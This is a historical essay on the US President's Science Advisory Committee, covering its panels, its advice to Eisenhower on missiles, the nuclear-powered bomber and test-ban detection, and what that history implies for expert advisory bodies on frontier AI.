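# What the history of the President's Science Advisory Committee implies for expert advice to governments on frontier AI

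## What PSAC was and why it is compared with AI advisory bodies

The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) was a White House committee of outside scientists and engineers. It advised four US presidents from November 1957 until Richard Nixon abolished it in early 1973. Its subjects ranged from missiles and nuclear test bans to pesticides and science teaching. Its members kept their jobs in universities and companies and came to Washington for two days a month.

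Governments now face a similar difficulty with artificial intelligence. They have to make decisions about a technology that few of their officials know in depth, and many of the people who do know it work for the companies that sell it. Several governments have set up expert bodies in response. PSAC is a useful comparison because it had unusual influence over a president for a few years and then lost it. In the introduction to Lester's *The Papers of the President's Science Advisory Committee, 1957-1961* (1986), the historian Alex Roland writes that the United States has seen no such collaboration between a president and scientists before or since.

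### From the 1951 committee to the White House

PSAC grew out of a weaker body, the Science Advisory Committee. In April 1951, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman asked Oliver Buckley, the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to chair this new committee of eleven members. Four of them served because of other posts they held, such as director of the National Science Foundation. In his letter to Buckley, published by the Truman Library, Truman placed the committee inside the Office of Defense Mobilization, the agency in charge of preparing the country for war. The committee was to be available to both the agency's director and the president, and Truman promised to call on it "from time to time."

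Rigden (2007), in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*, writes that Truman never sought the committee's advice and that its members came close to resigning together. Roland, in Lester's guide, gives a slightly milder account, in which Truman seldom consulted the committee and it seldom volunteered anything. Roland attributes much of this to the layers of bureaucracy between the scientists and the president.

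On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind. President Dwight Eisenhower met the committee eleven days later. Its chairman at the time, the physicist I. I. Rabi, urged him to appoint a science adviser, and James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), added that the adviser would need a committee to support him. Eisenhower agreed to both and gave Killian the new post in early November. On November 21, by most accounts, he moved the old committee into the White House, enlarged it and renamed it.

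### How the committee worked

PSAC had eighteen members on staggered four-year terms. The *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, an appendix to the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* (1974), gives the fullest short description of the arrangement. The only full-time figure at the top was the science adviser, a presidential aide who carried the committee's advice to the president. PSAC formally nominated its own chairman, as the Eisenhower Library's *White House Office, Office of the Special Assistant for Science and Technology* (1977) notes, but the chairman was always the science adviser. A staff that included about a dozen scientists worked for both the adviser and the committee.

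| Chairman and science adviser | Years | President |
|---|---|---|
| James Killian | 1957–1959 | Eisenhower |
| George Kistiakowsky | 1959–1961 | Eisenhower |
| Jerome Wiesner | 1961–1964 | Kennedy, briefly Johnson |
| Donald Hornig | 1964–1969 | Johnson |
| Lee DuBridge | 1969–1970 | Nixon |
| Edward David | 1970–1973 | Nixon |

The years follow the Physics History Network's *United States. President's Science Advisory Committee*, except for David's start, which the network lists as 1971 and the 1974 appendix lists as 1970. The appendix also lists 1963 as the end of Wiesner's term.

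PSAC's eighteen members met every month except August, but they could not have covered its range of subjects by themselves. Most of the work was done by panels, temporary groups of members and outside specialists that each studied one question. Several hundred scientists served on them over the years. About half of the panels' studies under Eisenhower dealt with national security, according to the Eisenhower Library's *U.S. President's Science Advisory Committee* (1975).

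The formerly secret President's Science Advisory Committee memorandum (1959) lists, in 37 numbered items, the committee's main actions in its first eighteen months. David Beckler, PSAC's executive officer, prepared the list for Killian in May 1959. The panels were small. Five people covered ballistic missiles, and ten, with about seven consultants, covered defense against them. Some questions came from Eisenhower, the National Security Council, the State Department or the director of the US Information Agency, and PSAC took up many others on its own initiative.

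One case shows how a question from the State Department led to action by other agencies. The department wanted to know whether a country could hide a nuclear test by exploding the bomb far out in space. Killian appointed a panel of thirteen scientists and engineers under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, which reported on March 16, 1959. The full committee discussed the report that day and the next. It noted the panel's conclusion that hiding a large test would be very costly, but declined to guess how much that cost would matter to a treaty. Killian sent the report, with the committee's views, to the State and Defense Departments, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA. In April he met the deputy secretary of defense and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and their agencies took on the further work the panel had recommended. A working group of the panel met again on May 1 to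 study how instruments on the ground might detect such tests.

PSAC could keep studying a question, but it could not carry out its recommendations or require agencies to follow them. It ran no laboratories and managed no programs. The *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations* describes its purpose as providing independent advice that could "check and counterbalance" the sometimes self-serving recommendations that agencies sent to the White House. For example, an Air Force general who wanted money to build a missile knew more about it than the president did, and PSAC gave the president someone else to consult.

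### Frontier AI, and the difference between advising, testing and regulating

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model may write software, answer questions about virology and search a company's network for weaknesses, so nobody can judge its risks by looking at one intended use. A few companies ("developers" below) build these models. They know what went into the training, what their internal tests found and what the next model can do, and a government that relies on published material will learn these things late or never. Developers also have a financial interest in how the government judges the risks. This puts a minister or president in something like Eisenhower's position with the Air Force general. The large difference is that Eisenhower could order the Air Force to open its files, whereas a government has no automatic power to make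 a private company do so.

Outside help can take several forms, and PSAC provided only one of them.

*Advising* means giving a decision-maker facts, judgments and recommendations that they are free to ignore. PSAC did this, and so does the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which Congress created in a 2020 law. In a draft report for the incoming Trump administration, NAIAC (2025) said its legal duty is to advise the president and the White House on matters related to the government's national AI initiative.

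*Testing* means examining the technology directly. For frontier AI, testers give a model questions and tasks to find out which dangerous abilities it has and whether its safeguards work, ideally before the public can use it. Britain's AI Security Institute and a unit of the US Commerce Department do this work. It requires permanent staff, computers and, above all, access to the model.

*Regulating* means making binding rules and punishing those who break them. In PSAC's day, the Atomic Energy Commission regulated civilian nuclear reactors, since nobody could run one without its license.

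These distinctions blur in practice, because a test result is often the best advice available, but they affect what one can fairly ask of each body. PSAC did not perform experiments itself, but it could count on agencies with bombs and rockets to do so. In early 1958 the physicist Nicholas Christofilos proposed that a nuclear explosion high above the earth would leave a belt of electrons trapped in the planet's magnetic field, with possible military uses. At PSAC's suggestion, 25 scientists spent part of February studying the idea at a University of California laboratory, and they recommended trying it. PSAC's representatives took the proposal to the National Security Council, Eisenhower approved it, and the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency set off the explosions that August and September. An advisory committee on AI also needs someone to run tests for it, whether a public testing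 body or the developers' own laboratories, and the choice affects how independent its advice is.

### Six features for the comparison

*Public advocates, private advisors* (2024), a Rice University study of PSAC's present-day successor, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), uses four criteria to examine what makes an advisory committee matter: how independent it is, under what conditions it works, what kind of advice it gives, and how much publicity it seeks. The study distinguishes an instrumental role, supplying substance that officials use, from a symbolic one, in which eminent names lend support to what officials have already decided. Independence and private deliberation suggest the instrumental role, while a committee that visibly depends on the person who appointed it and has a glowing public image is more likely to play the symbolic one.

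PSAC's history suggests a slightly different list, with more weight on secrecy and on the adviser's own stake, because both are major concerns with weapons and with frontier AI.

The *trust of the leader* comes first, because little else matters without it. Vannevar Bush, who led American military research in the Second World War, had an easy rapport with Franklin Roosevelt but never developed one with Truman. Bush left office, and Roland concludes that a science adviser needs a close personal relationship with the president.

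*Classified access* means having both a security clearance and practical permission to see secret government information. An adviser can have one without the other. Killian's office had to establish procedures for receiving intelligence from the CIA, and the office's files on the subject run from 1958 to 1960. Much of the comparable material on frontier AI belongs to the developers, and a government clearance does not give advisers access to it.

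*Technical expertise* covers both the members and the specialists they can borrow. PSAC's panels let eighteen people draw on hundreds.

A *conflict of interest* is a stake, financial or otherwise, that an adviser has in the decision. A physicist who recommends a new particle accelerator may gain from it through his university or his field, even if he owns no shares. The people who know a technology best usually have some such stake, so a rule that excludes everyone with a conflict will also exclude a lot of expertise.

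*Mr. President, What About...?*, Mervis's report on a meeting of past and present science advisers, describes a dilemma about publication. Advice has to stay confidential to be useful to a president, yet the advisers' authority depends on the public accepting their expertise. PSAC leaned toward confidentiality. Of the 37 items in Beckler's memorandum for the committee, the White House had released a report or statement on five by May 1959 and planned to release two more.

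*Protection from dismissal* is how hard it is for a leader to remove the advisers or close the body. Staggered terms gave PSAC some continuity from one president to the next. But because a president had created it by his own decision, a later president could abolish it the same way. A statute like NAIAC's makes abolition harder, but it can't ensure that a president listens to the advice.

### The evidence on PSAC

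Much of what people believe about PSAC comes from its former members. Killian wrote a memoir, Kistiakowsky published his White House diary, and others gave long interviews. They had reason to praise the committee, because it was their own work and, by the time most of them looked back on it, they wanted it restored. In 1984 three former members, Rabi, Robert Bacher and Emanuel Piore, discussed PSAC at a conference on Eisenhower's presidency with Andrew Goodpaster, who had been Eisenhower's staff secretary. Killian and the physicist Hans Bethe, also a former member, sent written comments. The published transcript, *President's Science Advisory Committee Revisited* (1986), concludes that the White House should have a similar structure again.

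Accounts based on memory also simplify events. Bethe told Rigden that the October 1957 meeting with Eisenhower was an "unforgettable hour," and Rigden describes Sputnik as suddenly giving scientists access to the president. But according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), Rabi and his colleagues had already met Eisenhower on March 29 of that year, six months before the launch. At that meeting, Rabi mentioned an earlier one, and Eisenhower praised the group's contribution. Sputnik therefore widened the access that the committee already had, at least under Eisenhower.

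The insiders' accounts are still useful, and some of their admissions are more informative than their praise. One shows that the president also influenced the scientists. Wang (2015), in *Sputnik Moments*, quotes Kistiakowsky's recollection that he joined PSAC seeing himself as a "technician" who would carry out his superiors' policies, and that his talks with Eisenhower made him think more independently about what the policies were for.

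Historians have since worked through PSAC's records. The Eisenhower Library holds about 4,600 pages of them and some 36,000 from the science adviser's office. Security rules kept part of the material closed, including many handwritten meeting notes that the Defense Department refused to declassify because nobody could read them. Roland, introducing the microfilm edition of the PSAC papers, judges the committee almost as favorably as its members did, but finds the scientists more self-serving about support for science. *In Sputnik's Shadow* (2008), Wang's history of the committee and the most thorough one, argues that "technological skepticism" held PSAC together, in that its members were as ready to tell a president what a technology could not do as what it could.

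Hamblin's review of Wang's book, *Science and Technology for Every Man, Woman, and Child* (2010), asks whether PSAC told presidents unwelcome truths or mainly gave scientists a foothold in government. Hamblin likes Wang's answer because it avoids a simple story of stubborn politicians ignoring sober experts. Reviewers had criticized Gregg Herken's earlier history, *Cardinal Choices* (1992), for telling that story. Hamblin also thinks PSAC suited Eisenhower and hardly any president after him.

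Accounts still differ on when PSAC's influence declined, and the date affects whether its structure seems worth copying. Rigden ends the scientists' period of real influence in January 1961, when Eisenhower left office. Brooks, a Harvard physicist and former PSAC member, extends the "high-water mark" of such committees to Kennedy's assassination in 1963. Wang sees a steady erosion that began under Kennedy. If Rigden is right, PSAC's success owed most to one president's temperament, and copying its structure would achieve little. Brooks's dating leaves more room for the structure to have mattered. The surviving papers do not settle the question, partly because the collections of PSAC's own records listed by the Physics History Network stop in 1961, so the documents are richest for the years in which the committee did best.

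## How PSAC won Eisenhower's trust, 1957 to 1960

Eisenhower already knew and liked some of these scientists when Sputnik went up. He had met Rabi, a physics professor at Columbia University, soon after the war, when Eisenhower became the university's president. According to Rigden, Eisenhower greeted Rabi as one of the university's employees, and Rabi replied that the faculty were not its employees, they were the university. The two became friends.

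Killian earned his place through his earlier work for Eisenhower. In March 1954 Eisenhower met the old Science Advisory Committee to discuss what science could do for national security. The meeting led to the Technological Capabilities Panel, 42 men under Killian who studied the danger of a surprise nuclear attack and reported a year later. In *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee*, Garwin (2012) credits the panel with speeding up the long-range missile program and originating the U-2 spy plane. Garwin, a physicist who later sat on PSAC, dates the committee's first important contact with Eisenhower to 1954, more than three years before Sputnik.

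### The meeting of October 15, 1957

Eisenhower opened the October meeting by asking whether the Soviets were outdistancing American science. According to his aide Andrew Goodpaster's minutes, which Rigden quotes, Rabi answered that the United States still had some advantages but that the Soviets had picked up great momentum. Rabi said they could pass the Americans just as the Americans had passed Western Europe over twenty or thirty years.

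Edwin Land, the president of Polaroid, then argued that science needed the president. He said the Soviets were teaching their young people to enjoy science, while Americans concentrated on mass-producing things they already knew how to make. Eisenhower liked the argument. He said he wanted to create an attitude toward science like the one Americans had toward athletics, and that one speech would not be enough.

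Rabi asked for a science adviser only after this. He argued that many of the policy questions reaching a president had a strong scientific component. Killian proposed a committee to support the adviser, and said that the government's research programs needed leadership more than money. That probably appealed to a president who worried about the budget.

Eisenhower does not seem to have planned the appointment. According to Time's *Turnabout*, when a reporter asked him a few weeks earlier whether he might name a science adviser, he replied, "I hadn't thought of that." On November 7 he announced on television and radio that he had chosen Killian to make sure the missile and science programs fitted together. His formal letter to Killian a month later put national security first among the adviser's duties.

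### Why Eisenhower wanted outside scientists

Each of the armed services had its own missile program and wanted more money for it. Eisenhower believed this rivalry was partly why the defense budget was growing, and Sputnik made the increases harder to resist. Military and intelligence officials leaked alarming estimates of Soviet strength. Eisenhower thought the supposed "missile gap" was a scare tactic, but he could not reveal the secret information that led him to think so.

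Eisenhower, a former general, could judge the services' claims about strategy but not whether a new rocket fuel would work, and nearly everyone in the government who could judge that was working on the program in question. Kistiakowsky, Killian's successor, later explained that PSAC's scientists had seemed to Eisenhower "less tainted by particular interests." A few months before he died in 1969, Eisenhower told Killian that they were one of the few groups in Washington that had seemed "to help the country and not to help themselves."

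This independence was only partial. The President's Science Advisory Committee (1958) membership list includes two vice presidents of Bell Telephone Laboratories, which developed missile defenses for the Army. But Eisenhower cared most that no member owed his place on the committee to a military service.

### From a panel to the president

The ballistic missile panel, which Kistiakowsky chaired, shows how quickly advice could reach Eisenhower. In February 1958 it recommended that the government keep developing the Thor missile and drop the competing Jupiter. On March 4 it gave Killian a technical analysis of the whole field and an outline of a national program. Killian sent the paper to Eisenhower on March 8, and two days later he and Kistiakowsky met with the president to discuss missiles. The secretary of defense received a copy on March 18, so the president had heard the argument before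 the Pentagon could weaken it.

Other reports took a slower route, according to Beckler's list of PSAC's actions. The panel on antisubmarine warfare, under the physicist Harvey Brooks, worked for more than nine months and found the Navy poorly equipped to deal with missile-carrying submarines. PSAC sent the report to the Navy for comment before passing it to the secretary of defense. The chief of naval operations responded favorably, and the Navy paid for a follow-up study by 40 scientists and engineers. Showing the Navy the report first gave it a chance to correct mistakes and also got it to act.

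The panels kept working after their first reports. The missile panel reported again in July and December 1958 and in April 1959, the last time after visiting the contractor that was building the Titan missile. The managers of a military program therefore had to answer to people who remembered the managers' promises from the year before.

Most of this influence passed through the science adviser. The full committee met Eisenhower only about once a year, according to the Eisenhower Library, while the adviser saw him regularly. In a *Memorandum of Conference with the President* published by the State Department, Killian and the secretary of defense meet with Eisenhower, who reviews the priorities of the missile programs and says he wants future missiles under central control. In another meeting record the department published, Killian, Eisenhower and Goodpaster were the only people present.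 They discussed moving the Army's rocket engineers to the new space agency, which they expected the Army to oppose.

Kistiakowsky kept this access and was careful about the limits of his expertise. According to the State Department minutes, when Eisenhower raised the suspension of nuclear tests with him, Kistiakowsky replied that it had become a political rather than a technical judgment. An adviser who sometimes says that a question is not technical is easier to believe when he does claim technical authority.

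Questions that involved several departments went to the National Security Council, where the president discussed defense and foreign policy with his senior officials. Eisenhower suggested, for example, that PSAC work out what the country should do in space and who should run the program. A panel under the physicist Edward Purcell prepared the material, PSAC presented it to the council on March 6, 1958, and the White House published a general account three weeks later.

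In November 1958, Killian's staff consulted PSAC members and wrote a memorandum on technical questions in the coming defense budget, from the protection of the nuclear bombers to ground and sea forces. It went to Eisenhower, the director of the Bureau of the Budget, and the president's national security assistant. Beckler did not record what the bureau did with it. But the bureau's job was to question agencies' requests, and a memorandum like this gave its staff technical reasons for doing so.

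Budget discussions also led to requests for the scientists' advice. In December 1957, during a discussion of the defense budget, Eisenhower asked for a review of a proposed particle accelerator. One PSAC member looked at it first. A joint panel of PSAC and the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee then drew up a national plan for such machines, and Killian took it to Eisenhower in April 1959. Eisenhower approved the accelerator the panel recommended, a two-mile-long machine at Stanford University that cost about $100 million.

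### Technological skepticism

Much of this advice reflected what Wang calls "technological skepticism", which *Sputnik Moments* defines as a recognition that technology can do only so much to solve social and political problems. This attitude included a high regard for basic research, because people who understand the underlying science can better judge what an engineering program is likely to achieve. Wang's newspaper essay *Living in the shadow of Sputnik* (2007) emphasizes the negative advice and gives the nuclear-powered bomber as an example of the waste that PSAC wanted to prevent.

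In 1958, a PSAC panel on missile defense under Jerome Wiesner pointed out that an attacker could send decoys along with the real warheads. In February 1959 it concluded that, until at least 1965, spreading out, hiding and reinforcing American forces would protect them more cheaply and reliably than trying to shoot down missiles.

Much of Beckler's list shows support for military technology rather than skepticism. PSAC's panels wanted vigorous work on solid rocket fuel and faster construction of the radar system meant to warn of a missile attack. Killian and Kistiakowsky were also confident about the existing missiles. According to minutes published by the State Department, Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower that the first generation had only engineering problems left, not scientific ones. I think this strengthens Wang's thesis, as long as skepticism means asking how a thing would work rather than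 a general dislike of new weapons. PSAC's objections were more believable because its advisers often supported other projects.

### The nuclear-powered bomber

American work on a nuclear-powered aircraft began in 1946 and grew into a joint project of the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission. The Air Force wanted a bomber with practically unlimited range, and a nuclear-powered plane would almost never need to refuel. An ordinary jet engine burns fuel to heat air, which rushes out of the back and pushes the plane forward. In the proposed engine, a reactor would supply the heat. General Electric worked on a version in which the air passed straight through the reactor, and Pratt & Whitney worked on one in which liquid metal carried the heat from the reactor to the air.

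The difficulties were clear early on. The reactor had to run hot enough to propel a heavy aircraft, yet the reactor and the shielding that protected the crew from radiation had to be light enough to fly. In 1948 a group of scientists produced the Lexington Report. The Air Force quoted its statement that some version of nuclear flight was probably achievable, according to a history from Idaho National Laboratory (2024), where much of the testing took place. Scientists and budget officials quoted its warning that a crash would leave the site uninhabitable. The report also estimated that the work would take fifteen years, by which time guided missiles might have made the bomber obsolete (Idaho National Laboratory, 2024). Robert Oppenheimer was among the physicists who thought the idea "perhaps bordered on lunacy," according to Smithsonian magazine's *The World Wasn't Ready for Nuclear-Powered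 Bombers* (2025).

After Sputnik, the project's supporters had a new argument, that a nuclear-powered flight would show the world that the United States could still be first. A congressional subcommittee appealed directly to Eisenhower in October 1957. In December the secretary of the Air Force asked for a faster program that would put a nuclear engine in an existing type of aircraft, and the Navy proposed using a British flying boat.

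Killian appointed a panel of four in January 1958 under the physicist Robert Bacher, and the Defense Department told Congress that it would wait for the panel's review. On February 11 the panel reported that existing technology could not produce an aircraft that met the Air Force's requirements, and it recommended putting most of the effort into a reliable, high-temperature reactor. After the Defense Department reconstituted the panel as its own, the panel called the Air Force's target of a first flight in January 1962 very doubtful and advised against both services' accelerated programs. Eisenhower met defense and atomic energy officials that month and rejected the early flight.

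The main disagreement was over what engineers would learn from an early flight. Advocates of an early flight argued that aviation had always advanced through prototypes of limited performance. Bacher's panel wanted the effort to go into the reactor first. The Pentagon's research director later argued that a plane built from available materials would have little room for improvement, and that an early flight program would delay work on the reactor, on which everything else depended.

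Two military groups had reached this conclusion before PSAC did. GAO's *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*, an audit for Congress, reports that a board of Air Force officers judged the requirement unachievable in May 1957 and that a panel of generals agreed in June. Bacher's panel added little to their technical finding, but it had the advantage of reporting to the president's own adviser when the president had to decide.

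The decision slowed the program but did not end it. In October 1958 the Air Force asked for $146.7 million for the next budget year, including money for two test aircraft, and the Defense Department allowed $75 million and no flight program. The following July, Herbert York, the department's director of research and engineering, concluded that the project was still at least four years from a plane that could "just barely fly." York had earlier chaired a PSAC panel, and his post came out of a Pentagon reorganization that PSAC had supported. Experts still disagreed, and the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers favored flight tests that same summer.

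President Kennedy canceled the nuclear aircraft project in March 1961, saying that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote possibility. Nobody had built a prototype. GAO put the total spent at $1,040 million, about half from the Air Force and nearly all the rest from the Atomic Energy Commission. A first experimental flight would have cost at least another billion dollars, according to Time's *Grounded by the Budget*.

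The example supports Wang's account of what PSAC was good at, but it also shows that a correct negative judgment can achieve little by itself. Spending continued for three years after Bacher's report, partly because the panel itself had recommended more reactor research. The project's defenders in Congress blamed its failure on indecision at the top and complained that seven advisory committees had reviewed it in a decade. GAO partly agreed. It found that temporary review groups had few members in common and had relied on short visits and briefings, and that a permanent group would have worked better.

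### Did PSAC change Eisenhower's mind?

The bomber is poor evidence that PSAC changed Eisenhower's mind, because he already wanted to restrain military spending and might have refused the accelerated program even without the scientists' support. Better evidence would be a case in which someone recorded his view beforehand, the scientists argued for something different, and he then changed course for no other obvious reason. If he had merely picked advisers who agreed with him, we would expect him to have known their opinions when he appointed them and to have ignored them when they disagreed.

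Wang describes Killian's appointment as a conscious choice by Eisenhower between two groups of scientists. One gathered around Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, who called Sputnik a worse defeat than Pearl Harbor and wanted many more nuclear weapons. The other, more moderate group included Rabi and Killian, who thought the United States was still ahead militarily and should improve its research and education. Eisenhower chose the second group partly because he knew its members were more sympathetic to arms control. He did not choose by party, since at least half of PSAC's members were reportedly Democrats.

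Minutes from October 29, 1957, published by the State Department, show that Eisenhower already found a halt to nuclear testing attractive when Rabi pressed him for one, but did not simply take Rabi's side. Rabi called it a tragedy that the United States had not stopped testing before the latest Soviet tests. Eisenhower answered that he had often said the country should agree to stop while it was ahead. Rabi also told him that it had been a great mistake to accept the views of Teller and the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who opposed a halt. Eisenhower replied that he had seen the two men at the request of a congressional committee and thought them eminent in their field. He asked the rival scientists to meet and work out a common view.

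The space program is a clearer case of persuasion. Eisenhower at first wanted the Defense Department to run it, and he saw little point in sending probes to the moon because the country had no enemies there. Killian and PSAC argued that military control would restrict scientific research and make cooperation with other countries harder. Eisenhower accepted their plan for a civilian agency, which became NASA.

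The scientists also persuaded Eisenhower to support research funding, despite his fiscal conservatism. When Rabi raised cuts to basic research with him early in 1957, Eisenhower was sympathetic but took no action. By 1960 he was telling PSAC, "I am convinced that basic research is a federal responsibility." He may have said this partly out of politeness, but he had also approved the expensive Stanford accelerator. The scientists' own fields stood to gain from such funding.

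Eisenhower also influenced his advisers, which makes their later agreement harder to interpret. Wiesner, for example, adopted Eisenhower's view that the country needed enough nuclear weapons but did not need more than the Soviets had, and argued for it in the next administration. In his farewell address in January 1961, Eisenhower warned that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite," and many listeners thought he had turned against his advisers. Eisenhower was alarmed when Kistiakowsky told him this, and explained that he had meant scientists tied to the arms industry. Kistiakowsky found Eisenhower's worries very similar to those he had heard from PSAC's members.

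Wang's evidence suggests that Eisenhower chose scientists who shared his general outlook, and that they then changed his mind on particular questions, including some that cost money. Hamblin puts more weight on the match between them, writing that PSAC "fit Ike like a glove." The same White House post would have worked very differently with another scientist in it. A president who wanted a rapid nuclear buildup in 1957 could have appointed Teller and had an eminent physicist's support for it.

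## Secret information, weapons expertise and conflicts of interest in PSAC

Eisenhower brought PSAC's members into the White House because he trusted them, but they would have been of little use there with only public information. Much of their work dealt with national security, and the government kept most of the relevant facts secret. The members had clearances to see this material, and several had produced some of it.

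### What secret information allowed, and what it cost

Many of PSAC's physicists had learned about weapons by building them. During the Second World War, Bethe ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and Kistiakowsky ran its explosives division. Rabi and Purcell worked on radar at MIT. Other members came from industrial laboratories such as Bell Labs, where they had seen how long it takes to turn a promising device into a reliable one.

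Garwin was younger and learned about nuclear weapons after the war. In *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"*, Garwin (2022) recalls learning about them in his first week as a summer consultant at Los Alamos in 1950. The next summer he asked Teller what was new. Teller said he needed an experiment that would convince even the most skeptical that a new hydrogen bomb design would work. Garwin wrote one up in July 1951, and it led to the November 1952 test, the first of a full-scale hydrogen bomb.

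Weapons officials could usually silence a critic by pointing out that he had not seen the data, but this did not work against PSAC. In April 1958, Bethe disagreed with Teller about nuclear testing before a Senate subcommittee. The newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (1958) called this especially significant because it was the first time a scientist of equal rank, with access to all the classified information, had contradicted Teller.

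Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, a chapter of *Advice and Dissent*, point out that scientists who sat on advisory committees at several levels also had the advantage of being able to hear about a problem from the engineers and take it straight to the top. A report sent up through a department had to pass several officials who could each cut something, few of whom had anything to add.

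Some of this advice concerned programs whose existence was secret. In July 1971 Edwin Land's panel on spy satellites, with Garwin acting for Land, urged the government to build a satellite that would transmit electronic images to the ground, and to drop a rival design that the panel thought riskier. Edward David, then the science adviser, disagreed. In August Garwin and another panel member, Sidney Drell, secretly briefed Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. Kissinger approved the electronic satellite the next month, and it went into service in January 1977.

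Outsiders could not check such advice, and the advisers often could not publish their reasons for it. Bethe's 1958 report on a test ban was still secret eight years later, so Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, had to infer its contents from Bethe's testimony, although they interviewed Bethe, Teller, Eisenhower and Eisenhower's science advisers. Most of PSAC's military reports were still secret in 1974. Congressional committees could question nearly every government expert on nuclear testing except the science adviser and his staff, though Jacobson and Stein doubt that this deprived Congress of much information.

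Members could sometimes publish the physics without revealing classified information. In March 1968 Garwin and Bethe wrote an article on missile defense for *Scientific American*, which Garwin describes as a public summary of their work on PSAC's panels. Readers could follow the argument about decoys and radar, but they had to trust that nothing in the classified files contradicted it.

### Rival advice on a nuclear test ban

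The argument over nuclear testing is the best-documented case of PSAC's experts facing opponents who knew as many secrets as they did. Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric tests, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute. The fallout alarmed people in many countries. Garwin writes that Eisenhower had wanted a worldwide halt to testing some years earlier but could not persuade his own administration.

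Teller and Lawrence, who opposed a halt to testing, told Eisenhower in June 1957 that more tests could produce "clean" hydrogen bombs, which would cause much less fallout. Their claim left out a serious drawback, the weight of such bombs. Herbert York, who directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, had calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard one, according to the *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* of Gregg Herken's *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. York sent this figure to the Atomic Energy Commission in classified letters, so the public could not take it into account when judging Teller's claim.

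Teller also argued that the Soviets would cheat. He compared a test ban to the prohibition of alcohol and predicted that the bootlegger would win. He said no inspection system could give absolute assurance, especially when the technology was changing so fast.

In January 1958 the National Security Council discussed how nuclear testing was damaging America's reputation, and Killian offered a PSAC study. Bethe chaired the panel. York was the only other PSAC member among its eleven men, and the rest were military officers or government employees. All of them worked on nuclear weapons or on detecting foreign tests. Bethe had urged the government in 1950 to pledge never to use the hydrogen bomb first, but by his account most of the panel initially doubted that a test ban would help the United States.

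According to the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, a volume of declassified documents, the panel limited itself to asking whether a ban could be monitored and what each side would lose technically by stopping tests. Bethe (1958) told Killian in the cover letter that every member agreed with the report. Jacobson and Stein add that the members came to believe further tests would help the Soviets catch up in advanced weapons. PSAC then met at an Air Force base in Puerto Rico and advised Eisenhower that the country could risk stopping once it had finished the tests planned for 1958.

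The panel had far less evidence about detection than its unanimity suggested. No seismologist sat on the panel or on PSAC, although the panel could consult some. Its fifteen-page report gave weapons and detection equal space, but the National Security Council spent about five minutes of its 45-minute discussion of the report on detection.

### The network proposed at Geneva

Tests in the air are fairly easy to detect because they scatter radioactive debris. A bomb buried deep enough may leave no outside evidence except a tremor, and small earthquakes produce tremors too. Seismologists tried to tell explosions from earthquakes by the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outward on all sides, so every station should record an initial push. An earthquake usually pushes toward some stations and pulls away from others. The method fails when the signal is weak, because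 ordinary ground noise can hide the first push and make the following pull look like the start.

The United States had set off only one deep underground explosion, Rainier, in Nevada in September 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, roughly a tenth of the Hiroshima bomb's. Engineers had designed the shot to find out whether they could test without fallout, not to study detection, and had fitted few instruments. Stations up to about 650 miles away recorded it. So did one in Alaska, 2,350 miles away, but its operators might have missed the signal if they had not known when to look.

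With so little evidence, experts disagreed widely about how many stations a ban would require inside the Soviet Union. In the spring of 1958 Harrison Brown, a professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), told the Senate that ten would be enough. Frank Press, a seismologist at Caltech, thought that even with a hundred, some explosions of two kilotons or more might go undetected.

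Scientists from the two sides met in Geneva on July 1, 1958, for the Conference of Experts. Two of the three American members, James Fisk and Robert Bacher, belonged to PSAC. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had proposed Teller as the third, but met so much resistance that he recommended Lawrence instead. Lawrence fell seriously ill during the conference. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the scientists to treat their work as "a purely scientific technical job."

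The number of stations could not be decided on purely technical grounds, because it depended on how large a secret test the United States was willing to miss. The conference considered three networks.

| Proposal | Stations worldwide | Estimated performance against underground tests |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 | Identifies 5% of 1-kiloton tests, 50% of 5-kiloton tests and 90% of 20-kiloton tests (a Western estimate) |
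| Harold Brown and Richard Latter, two American scientists | About 650 | Identifies 90% of 1-kiloton tests |
| Western compromise | About 170 on land, plus ships | Recognizes 90% of continental earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton test, but few as weak as a 1-kiloton test |

Fisk tried desperately to find out from Washington whether the compromise carried an acceptable risk, but got no assurance. The two sides still adopted a similar system, with 170 to 180 posts. They expected that even with these posts, 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would look like explosions of about five kilotons, and that international inspectors could visit the sites. On August 21 the conference announced that a "workable and effective" control system was feasible, "with certain capabilities and limitations." Many people read this as a promise that a ban could be enforced. On August 22 Eisenhower offered to negotiate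 a ban.

### New measurements and a large hole

The agreement began to break down because of the last American tests before the negotiations. The series, Hardtack II, consisted of 37 events in Nevada between September 12 and October 30, 1958, according to the Defense Nuclear Agency. Eight were underground, and two of these, Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (19 kilotons), gave useful seismic data.

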